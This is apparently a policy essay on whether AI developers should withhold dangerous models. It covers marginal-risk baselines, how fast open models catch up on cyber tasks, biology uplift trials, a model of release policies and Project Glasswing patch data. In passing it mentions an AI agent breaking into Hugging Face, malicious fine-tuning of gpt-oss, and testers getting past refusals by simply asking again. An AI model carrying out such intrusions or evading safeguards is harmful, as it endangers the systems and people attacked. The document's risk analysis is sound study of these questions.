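The suggestion that companies give medical researchers the benefits of a model but withhold the model resembles a solution Mills heard in November. Under that proposal, the leading companies would keep the most advanced systems internal, and customers would get products built with them for science, business and other fields. Critics object that such a model can still do harm inside the company, and that it gives its owner power over everyone else.

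Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had not released, so withholding it had not protected Hugging Face. Theft is another danger. The Axios article that interstice reposted says some intelligence officials feared China could steal the developers' work on encryption. Keeping a finding secret makes it more valuable to a thief, and the company and the public might not learn of the theft until someone uses the finding.

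| Danger | Effect of keeping the model inside |
|---|---|
| Customers use it for attacks | Prevents them, unless the weights leak |
| Spies or criminals steal the weights | Helps somewhat, because fewer outside systems connect to the model |
| The model gets out of control in testing | Very little, since testing comes before release |
| Staff or managers misuse it | None, and outsiders are less likely to notice |
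| The company gains power over others | Makes this worse if no rival has a comparable model |

Withholding a model also removes a source of information about its faults. Häggström notes that users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after OpenAI released it. A company with a few thousand employees will try far fewer things than millions of customers. However, if one of the undiscovered abilities is catastrophic, customers should not be the ones to find it. Independent evaluators working inside the company could do some of the searching more safely, if the company shows them the relevant evidence.

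None of this makes release the safer choice in itself, because selling the model to the public would not make the developer's own copy harder to steal or easier to control. The first half of the objection is a reason to apply safeguards to internal use too, or not to train the model at all, as some employees proposed. Anthropic's six-week delay is a step in that direction because it allows time to secure the weights before a more valuable model exists. The 14-day wait is weaker because it only briefly postpones using a new model in capabilities research and does not apply to other internal uses.

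Concentrated power is a harder problem, because withholding can create it even when the company's motives are good. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. A company with such tools could apply them to chip design, drug development or its own next model while its competitors had only the public version. Withholding a model for safety would then also be the most profitable choice, and outsiders could not easily tell whether safety or profit had decided it.

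One test of a company's motive for withholding a capability is whether it also restricts its own use. A developer that keeps a dangerous capability from its customers but uses it freely in its own business is protecting its lead at least as much as the public. Anthropic and OpenAI do better on cryptography. Their December statement promised safeguards on both internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks. But the companies still know which algorithms are weak, while most people who depend on those algorithms don't, and they can replace them in their own systems first.

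How much that power matters depends on what the company withholds. Few people are worse off because a company refuses to share a recipe for a virus, so the fear of concentrated power is a poor reason to publish one. Withholding a general model that could do most kinds of skilled work could harm many people. The company could share some of the gains by publishing the proofs and drug candidates the model produced, but it would still choose which problems the model worked on.

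## Would the capability spread anyway?

Withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would misuse it cannot do the same damage by other means. Developers who say a capability will spread anyway are claiming that those people already have other means or soon will. Researchers test this claim by estimating the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds to what would exist without it.

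Suppose criminals use a newly published model in 400 break-ins in a year, and would have managed 350 of them with older tools. The marginal risk is 50 break-ins. A critic who blames the model for all 400 overstates the harm eightfold, but it is also wrong for the developer to reply only that criminals already had tools, because the model made 50 more break-ins possible.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

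*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. One of its examples is people making fake sexual images of others without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. In this case it is mostly individuals and online groups who make images of public figures or people they know.
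2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They let people with little skill make images of a specific person, and several known incidents had already harmed people.
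5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk. Nobody could stop the models spreading, since many run on a phone, but platforms and governments could act against versions tailored to this use and against people who share the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Here, people would go on misusing the models already released, even if later ones had better safeguards.

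Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, but they judged the marginal risk to be low for models that search software for flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models. A developer can watch how customers use a hosted model, but it might not recognise misuse because people often have legitimate reasons to look for flaws.

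The low estimate rested on three assumptions that the researchers stated in the sixth step: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Someone repeating the exercise in 2026 would have to check all three. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 greatly improved on earlier models' attack skills, and in July the safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's own investigators. The method is still sound, but the 2024 estimate for software flaws is out of date.

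Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They said those six were insufficient to show that open models increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They acknowledged that their framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

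The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took this approach in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It compared their risks and benefits with those of closed models and existing technology, and concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology also included marginal risk in its voluntary guidance on misuse. In the second draft, from January 2025, it recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure how much the model would help those people compared with what they could already use, and manage that risk before deployment.

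The NTIA's conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but a lack of evidence that a risk is high is not evidence that it is low, especially if few people have measured it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline. It adds that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm may follow, and that developers should test again when they change a model's training, tools or method of release.

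### The tools of 2023 or the best model now public

The result of such a comparison depends on the baseline, which is the tools and knowledge the researcher assumes people would have anyway. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

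When Anthropic tests whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons, it compares that help with what they could have done using the tools available in 2023. Other developers compare their models with what is available today. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 safety frameworks published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models. Microsoft, for example, considered how much a model adds beyond the open-weight models already available.

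An Anthropic experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each set of instructions for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier trial, 10 people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. A control group of six with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

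This example assumes that the internet-only group averaged 9 failures and uses that group as a stand-in for the world before capable AI. Mythos Preview reduced failures by 4.7, or slightly over half, compared with that group, and by 1.3, or 23 percent, compared with Opus 4.5. A developer could honestly describe the model as a large help or a small one, depending on the baseline.

The post-AI baseline also depends on which public model is used and whether its safeguards are on. Opus 4.6 was the newer public model, but people did worse with it than with Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three. People using Mythos Preview had 2.3 fewer failures than those using Opus 4.6. Anthropic also tested a version of Mythos Preview without its usual refusals, whereas members of the public who use a hosted model have to get past its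 safeguards. A fair post-AI baseline would therefore measure what people can get from a public model in practice, with its safeguards on.

None of these groups produced a complete set of instructions, and even the best attempts had two critical failures. Mythos Preview therefore did not increase the number of working protocols over either baseline. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if the average number of critical failures fell below 1.8, and it noted that even perfect instructions would be hard for experts to carry out. Fewer mistakes could still matter to a team that could correct the rest.

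Someone deciding whether to release one more model needs the post-AI baseline, which shows what that release would change. If a free model already gives the same help, withholding another will prevent little. But deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous requires the pre-AI baseline, because the other models are part of what is being judged. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

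### When one more release adds nothing

A second dangerous model can still add risk when a rival's already exists. Williams and colleagues point out that it would add no misuse risk only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing by using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

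Suppose 1,000 people want help with online fraud, and one developer's open model would work well for them. If only 600 of them know about that model and can run it, a second developer that removes the safeguards from a popular hosted model makes fraud easier for the other 400. The second developer would be wrong to say the capability was already public, since it was available only to people who knew about the open model and could run it.

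The claim is weaker still for accidents. *Marginal risk is BS* calls the idea an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and gives the hypothetical example of a careless virus laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Over a year, that chance is about 11 percent. If a second laboratory opens with the same standards, the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic within a year is about 21 percent. The second laboratory adds nearly as much risk as the first, so the first laboratory's existence does not justify opening it. This is a good objection to using the argument for accidents, but it does not apply to information that everyone already has.

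It is also difficult to assign responsibility when two developers release equally dangerous models at the same time. Like the ten gun dealers, each can truthfully say that holding back would have made no difference. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its critical category for models without which a specified disaster would not occur, so two equally capable models could each keep the other out of that category. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine could have prevented the disease by taking precautions, but some courts would hold all five liable.

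### How small increases add up

Another weakness of the post-AI baseline is that every release changes it. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each adds 10 percent to the risk left by the one before. A risk that starts at 1 rises to 1.1 after the first release, 1.21 after the second, and about 2.6 (1.1^10) after the tenth. Each developer can accurately report a 10 percent increase while the total more than doubles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, calls this "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

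The example assumes that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 5 percent after each release, it ends at about 1.55 times its starting level after ten releases. If they cut it by 10 percent, it ends slightly below that starting level. The risk therefore grows when releases add more than defenders remove, and ten small increases do not prove that this has happened.

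The simplest remedy is to fix the baseline. If no release may raise the risk to more than 50 percent above its starting level, the first four releases pass, because they bring it to 46 percent above. The fifth fails because it would bring the risk to 61 percent above. Under a moving baseline, all ten would have passed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard is clear and consistent, but could hold back a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. It also becomes less informative with age. By 2030 an ordinary model may be far more capable than the tools of 2023, and withholding it would protect nobody if free models could do the same things.

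A fixed baseline can also miss the combined effect of many models if developers apply it to one model at a time. Ten equally capable models might each stay just under the limit while together reaching many more criminals than one would. A cap on total risk would count them all. In the ten-release example, a cap at twice the starting risk would allow seven releases and block the eighth, even though the eighth developer's model was no more dangerous than the first's. Withdrawing an older hosted model might make room for it, but open models would count toward the cap as long as people had copies.

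Nobody yet knows how to calculate such a total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that there is little research on adding up AI risks as different as financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons and the erosion of trust. Separate caps for each kind of harm would be more practical than a single cap. The paper also criticizes companies for often leaving no safety margin for errors in their estimates, an omission that would matter a great deal near a cap.

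*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes more modest recommendations. Developers should state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort. Reporting results under both baselines would be even better, because a growing gap between them would reveal the creep.

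### How far open models lag

Commey lists several ways a capability can reach the public: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors or foreign developers. Even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens may not be small. If the chances over the next year are 30 percent for a rival's release, 20 percent for a theft that leads to publication and 25 percent for a successful copy, and the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 58 percent. The version that spreads also has to be an adequate substitute for the withheld one at the task in question. A model that matches the withheld one at finding software flaws may still be unable to break into a network by itself.

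The best recent evidence on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open models performed about as well at security tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

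AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a person with some technical background could do to ones that need an expert. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

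The networks had no active defenders. AISI regards these longer tests as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The models' safeguards hardly mattered, since DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but the testers just asked again.

Open models have caught up somewhat, but being a few months behind can still limit them to security tasks half as long as those the best models can complete, or shorter. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of security task the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead 2.8 times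 as long. The earlier lag of six to ten months corresponds to tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long.

These figures do not show how soon an open model would match a withheld one. A lag of four to seven months from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would put an open equivalent between early August and early November, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched had also been on sale for months, so rivals could study them and train on their answers, a practice called distillation. A withheld model gives rivals much less to copy. If distillation explains much of the short lag, closed developers are partly causing the spread they call inevitable by selling access to their models.

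The lag may also differ between fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but the July tests covered only security, so they don't measure the lag in biology.

### Training gpt-oss for misuse

Users can retrain an open model, so before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one for misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For security, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code.

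OpenAI then compared the retrained model with closed and open ones. In both fields it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below the "High" level of its safety framework. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This was a much better test than asking the model for something dangerous and recording a refusal. OpenAI also compared the model with o3, which gave it a benchmark for danger that did not depend on what other developers had released. The comparison with open models is more likely to let the accepted level of danger rise over time, since gpt-oss became part of the baseline for whoever released a model next. OpenAI could test only the training methods it had in 2025, but users can apply better ones to the same weights for years.

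### Novices in the laboratory

In biology, the baseline includes skills that people learn through hands-on practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could replace that practice. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory training, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). They worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no instruction in the experiments. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers.

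Five tasks represented the work needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether people completed the three central ones: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type used in gene therapy. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

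The AI group did better in some other respects. About 69 percent of it grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

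AI helped least with assembling DNA, because the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, but newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that hands-on experience is necessary. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial gives their argument some support, although it doesn't show that AI helped. Nine of 153 untrained people completed the central tasks in eight weeks, and five of those nine had only the internet. Some untrained people can evidently do this kind of biological work without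 AI, though a dangerous virus may be much harder to make.

### What a few months are worth

If open models will catch up within months, a developer that releases early because of its rivals is right that the capability will probably spread anyway. But until a rival releases something comparable, the developer's own release makes the capability public, so the developer cannot claim that the marginal risk of releasing is negligible.

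If an equally capable open model will soon appear anyway, releasing one now adds less harm, but also less benefit. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 8 a month and does harm worth 5, and the equivalent model will appear in six months. The release then adds 48 in benefits and 30 in harm. It still passes the public-interest test, but its advocates cannot count ten years of benefits against only six months of harm. This calculation does not apply to an open model that is ahead of every closed one, because no substitute is on its way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for such releases.

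If a developer gives defenders access first, the lag is roughly how long defenders have before the capability spreads. If they need a month to find the flaws in their software and the usual 90 days to repair them, they finish after about four months, which is the short end of AISI's range for the lag. Any delay in choosing partners or installing patches could use up the remaining time.

Withholding a model can be justified even if the capability eventually spreads anyway. If a capability adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, delaying it by six months saves 15,000 lives on average, even if everyone has it afterwards and nobody has used the time to prepare. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people lose while they wait.

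### What would settle it

A trial could compare the baselines directly by giving the same tasks to people with the new model, people with the best public model, and people with only the tools of 2023. It would need many more participants than any trial so far. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without help, detecting a doubling of that rate with the usual statistical confidence takes about 320 people in each group, or 960 for all three. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 per group, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

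Computer-based trials cost less but answer a narrower question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without scientific backgrounds for written questions and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for longer tasks involving code. Such a trial can show whether AI helps novices plan an experiment or analyse a sequence, but testing whether they can then keep the cells alive requires a laboratory.

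Records of real misuse would help too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tries to estimate how much AI added to the harm attackers did between December 2025 and August 2026, based on the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Anthropic can see what people do with its own models, but not whether the people it blocked went on to use an open model. Police and the companies that investigate break-ins are better placed to find out, by recording which models attackers used and whether they had tried others first.

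The most direct test of whether withheld capabilities spread anyway is how soon an open model matches Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. AISI has said it will keep testing open models, including Kimi K3. If open models match withheld models about as quickly as they match those on sale, withholding does little to slow the spread. If an open equivalent takes a year or more, withholding slows the spread considerably, and developers who said the capability was coming anyway were wrong about the timing, which was the part that mattered.

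## Whom does withholding delay?

The value of withholding a model depends on who has to wait, as well as on how long the wait is. If an open model took a year to match Mythos Preview, a hospital that needed a legal copy would wait the full year. A gang that stole a copy in the second month would wait two months, and a spy agency that had built its own model would not wait at all.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Their answer depends largely on whether each group could use the knowledge and would have obtained it anyway. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Who those people are depends on what a researcher publishes. Ready-made attack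 code helps people with hardly any skill, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A new scientific idea mainly helps expert teams that had nearly found it themselves.

A developer may say that withholding a model is pointless because a hostile state with a large intelligence agency could build its own. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that people should consider all the likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Withholding the model may keep it from hundreds of smaller groups even if it doesn't hinder the agency.

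They also think researchers should ignore the chance that someone else will soon publish the same work, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to choose a rule for everyone, and it would stop each of the ten gun dealers from using the others as an excuse. But a developer that wants to predict the effect of its own decision has to account for rivals' releases, because a gang can download a rival's model whether or not the rival should have published it.

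Knowing about an attack protects people only if someone can devise a defence and get it to everyone at risk. Software vendors can often do this by writing a patch in weeks and sending it out over the internet, but it is harder elsewhere. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does less for security in AI than in computer security.

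Disclosing ordinary software flaws usually helps defenders, and the standard practice is to publish each flaw after its vendor has had time to fix it. Releasing a model like Mythos Preview, which can find thousands of these flaws, is different because attackers can use it on programs whose maintainers have had no warning.

### Two waiting times

Commey puts these questions into a mathematical model with three groups of users. Capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can pursue a substitute if a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model that was easy to get but make little effort to find one. Defenders include companies, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software. The developer chooses one of four policies:

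- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or limits who may use it
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with default safeguards
- immediate open weights with default safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

For each policy, Commey adds up the public benefits and subtracts the harm from misuse, the harm from any delay and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. The policy with the highest total is best. Commey discounts later effects at a rate, ρ, of 0.35 a year, so an effect two years away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

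If the developer withholds the model, capable adversaries find an adequate substitute after 1/λS years on average, and defenders after 1/λD years. Commey assumes both waiting times are exponential, so a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already been looking. With the illustrative values λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, the average waits are about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

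The next step is to work out how much access each group has under restriction, counting earlier access for more.

1. A group that finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on. Adding up e^(−ρt) over all later times gives its discounted access, e^(−ρT)/ρ.
2. When T is exponential with rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ).
3. The group's average discounted access is therefore λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).
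4. This increases with λ, because λ/(λ + ρ) is the same as 1 − ρ/(λ + ρ).

So withholding gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. With the illustrative values, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, whereas immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Withholding takes 0.77 discounted years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders, but a developer would want adversaries to lose more.

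Commey's assumption that the two waiting times are independent probably exaggerates the gap. When a rival publishes open weights, adversaries and defenders can download them on the same day. The gap comes from routes that only one group will use, such as theft, or from differences in money and skill. The waiting times will be closer together if more substitutes arrive as open releases.

### Attackers with no substitute

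Releasing the model gives it to defenders, but also to adversaries who are still looking for a substitute and to opportunistic attackers who would never have found one. So even if capable adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, that does not by itself justify release.

Suppose a developer withholds a model from 100 capable gangs, 1,000 defenders and 10,000 amateurs, and the amateurs can't get a substitute. At Commey's rates, about 39 of the gangs and 497 of the defenders still have no substitute after a year. Suppose also that each month a gang with the model does 10 units of harm, an amateur with it does 0.02, and a defender with it prevents 1. If the developer had released the model to everyone, those 39 gangs would be adding 390 units of harm a month and those 497 defenders would be preventing 497, a net reduction of 107. The amateurs would add another 200, so release would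 increase harm by 93 units a month overall.

In this example, the case for withholding depends on the harm amateurs would do, although public arguments about powerful models tend to focus on hostile states. The example also shows why safeguards may be worth including in an open model even though experts can remove them. Under Commey's illustrative values, default safeguards stop 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 percent less effective. Here, those safeguards would cut the amateurs' harm to 76 and the defenders' contribution to 432, so release would do 34 more units of harm than it prevented, instead of 93.

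The same model may also be more useful to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders, even though the adversaries would have had a shorter wait for a substitute.

The argument for release is stronger when the adversary that matters most already has an equivalent model. Withholding then deprives defenders without delaying that adversary, so a developer can justify it only by the other misuse it prevents or by the danger of releasing copies that nobody can take back. A developer that cites a foreign state as its reason for withholding should therefore have some evidence that the state does not already have the capability.

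### The chance of a head start

A defender-first window is meant to protect defenders without arming amateurs, but it works only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ be the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, so that they take 1/μ years on average, and let τ be the length of the window in years. The chance that a defender finishes at about time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives the chance of success:

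μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defender would win a race with no time limit. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window closing. Commey's values give very different results for two windows of the same length.

| | Fast defenders | Slow defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate, μ | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average time to deploy protection | 4.8 months | 24 months |
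| Adversary's substitution rate, λS | 0.95 | 4 |
| Adversary's average wait | 12.6 months | 3 months |
| Chance of success, one-year window | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Chance of success, no time limit | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Extending a one-year window hardly helps in either case. Doubling the slow defenders' rate to 1 would raise their chance of success from 11 to 20 percent, whereas an unlimited window would leave it at 11 percent. A developer that wants a window to succeed should therefore spend money on helping people write, test and install patches before it considers a longer delay.

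The formula covers a single repair, but an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a company has ten flaws to fix, and each repair independently takes the same average time as the fast defenders' repair. The chance of finishing all ten in time is about 21 percent, compared with 70 percent for one. The formula also leaves out patches that fail and the risk that one of the chosen defenders leaks the model.

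### Which policy wins

With the illustrative values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which is slightly better than releasing open weights immediately with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

Commey recalculated the result for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs to see how much it depends on those values. The inputs include how fast each group finds substitutes, how much opportunistic attackers would do, and how much the public gains from access.

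| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best | Where it tends to win |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | Moderate opportunistic misuse, and many defenders who add to each other's work |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | Higher misuse, but defenders still gain a lot from eventual release |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | Severe misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes |
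| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | Very little misuse for safeguards to prevent |

These percentages show how much of a chosen range each policy occupies. They are not probabilities, and nobody knows how likely each part of the range is. Similarly, freezing temperatures make up 20 percent of the range from −10°C to 40°C and 43 percent of the range from −30°C to 40°C, but neither figure is the chance of frost tomorrow.

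These results also depend heavily on the choice of ranges. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7 percent of settings. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3 percent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent, and the share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.5 to 10.6 percent. Many of the results were also close. The defender-first window won in 642 settings, but in 118 of those its margin was less than 0.01, compared with a typical margin of about 0.23 across all settings.

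Controlled access came out best in 25.3 percent of the settings where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes relative to defenders, and in 12.9 percent of those where they were fastest. The difference was larger for opportunistic misuse, with controlled access best in 2.5 percent of the settings with the least misuse and 38.2 percent of those with the most. The choice therefore depends more on how much harm amateurs would do than on how fast capable adversaries are, although the argument that a capability will spread anyway is mostly about speed.

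Two assumptions favour release. First, in the main calculations, open weights always benefit the public more than controlled access does, apart from their effects on security, and only the size of the difference varies. Someone who thinks most people get more from a well-run hosted service than from a download they cannot run would reject that. Second, the discount rate is fixed at 35 percent a year, so a death in ten years counts for about 3 percent of a death today. Such a steep rate may suit software flaws, which soon go out of date, but not pandemics. Commey's separate penalty for irreversible losses partly offsets this, but its size is also an assumption.

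Commey then allowed for the time people need to start using published weights. Under the illustrative values, immediate release was better than a defender-first window only when defenders got the model working sooner than capable adversaries did. That condition is hard to meet with a model such as Kimi K3, which needs dozens of specialised chips.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Project Glasswing provides some evidence about how fast defenders work. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, many of which no outside firm had checked, to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had released patches for 629 of these, or about one in eight, though users may not have installed them.

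That suggests defenders are slow. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which seems fast, but that average leaves out the flaws that were still unpatched, which were the large majority.

The formula's result depends heavily on which of these figures is used. An average of two weeks means a rate of 26 a year. If maintainers had had the 5,087 reports for three months on average, patching one in eight would mean a rate of about 0.5 a year. Against an adversary with λS = 0.95, a one-year window has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at the faster rate and a 26 percent chance at the slower one. The slower rate probably understates how quickly dangerous flaws are patched, since the reports include minor bugs and false alarms that maintainers may never fix. Both rates leave out the time users take to install a patch.

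Patching speed also depends on who owns the code. Business customers using Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private reporting. The shared libraries that everyone relies on are therefore among the slowest to benefit from a defender-first window, unless someone pays for the repairs.

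Critics think Anthropic's record is worse than its dashboard suggests. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that in November a separate ledger Anthropic publishes marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already been unable to reconcile the ledger with the dashboard. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws, but the discrepancy appears in Anthropic's own figures.

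The flaws may also be less dangerous than they first seemed. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. A low rate of patching matters less if many of the unpatched flaws are harmless, though false alarms still take up maintainers' time.

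One of VulnCheck's criticisms seems to be mistaken. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, as Garrity also found, and this is better evidence of rediscovery.

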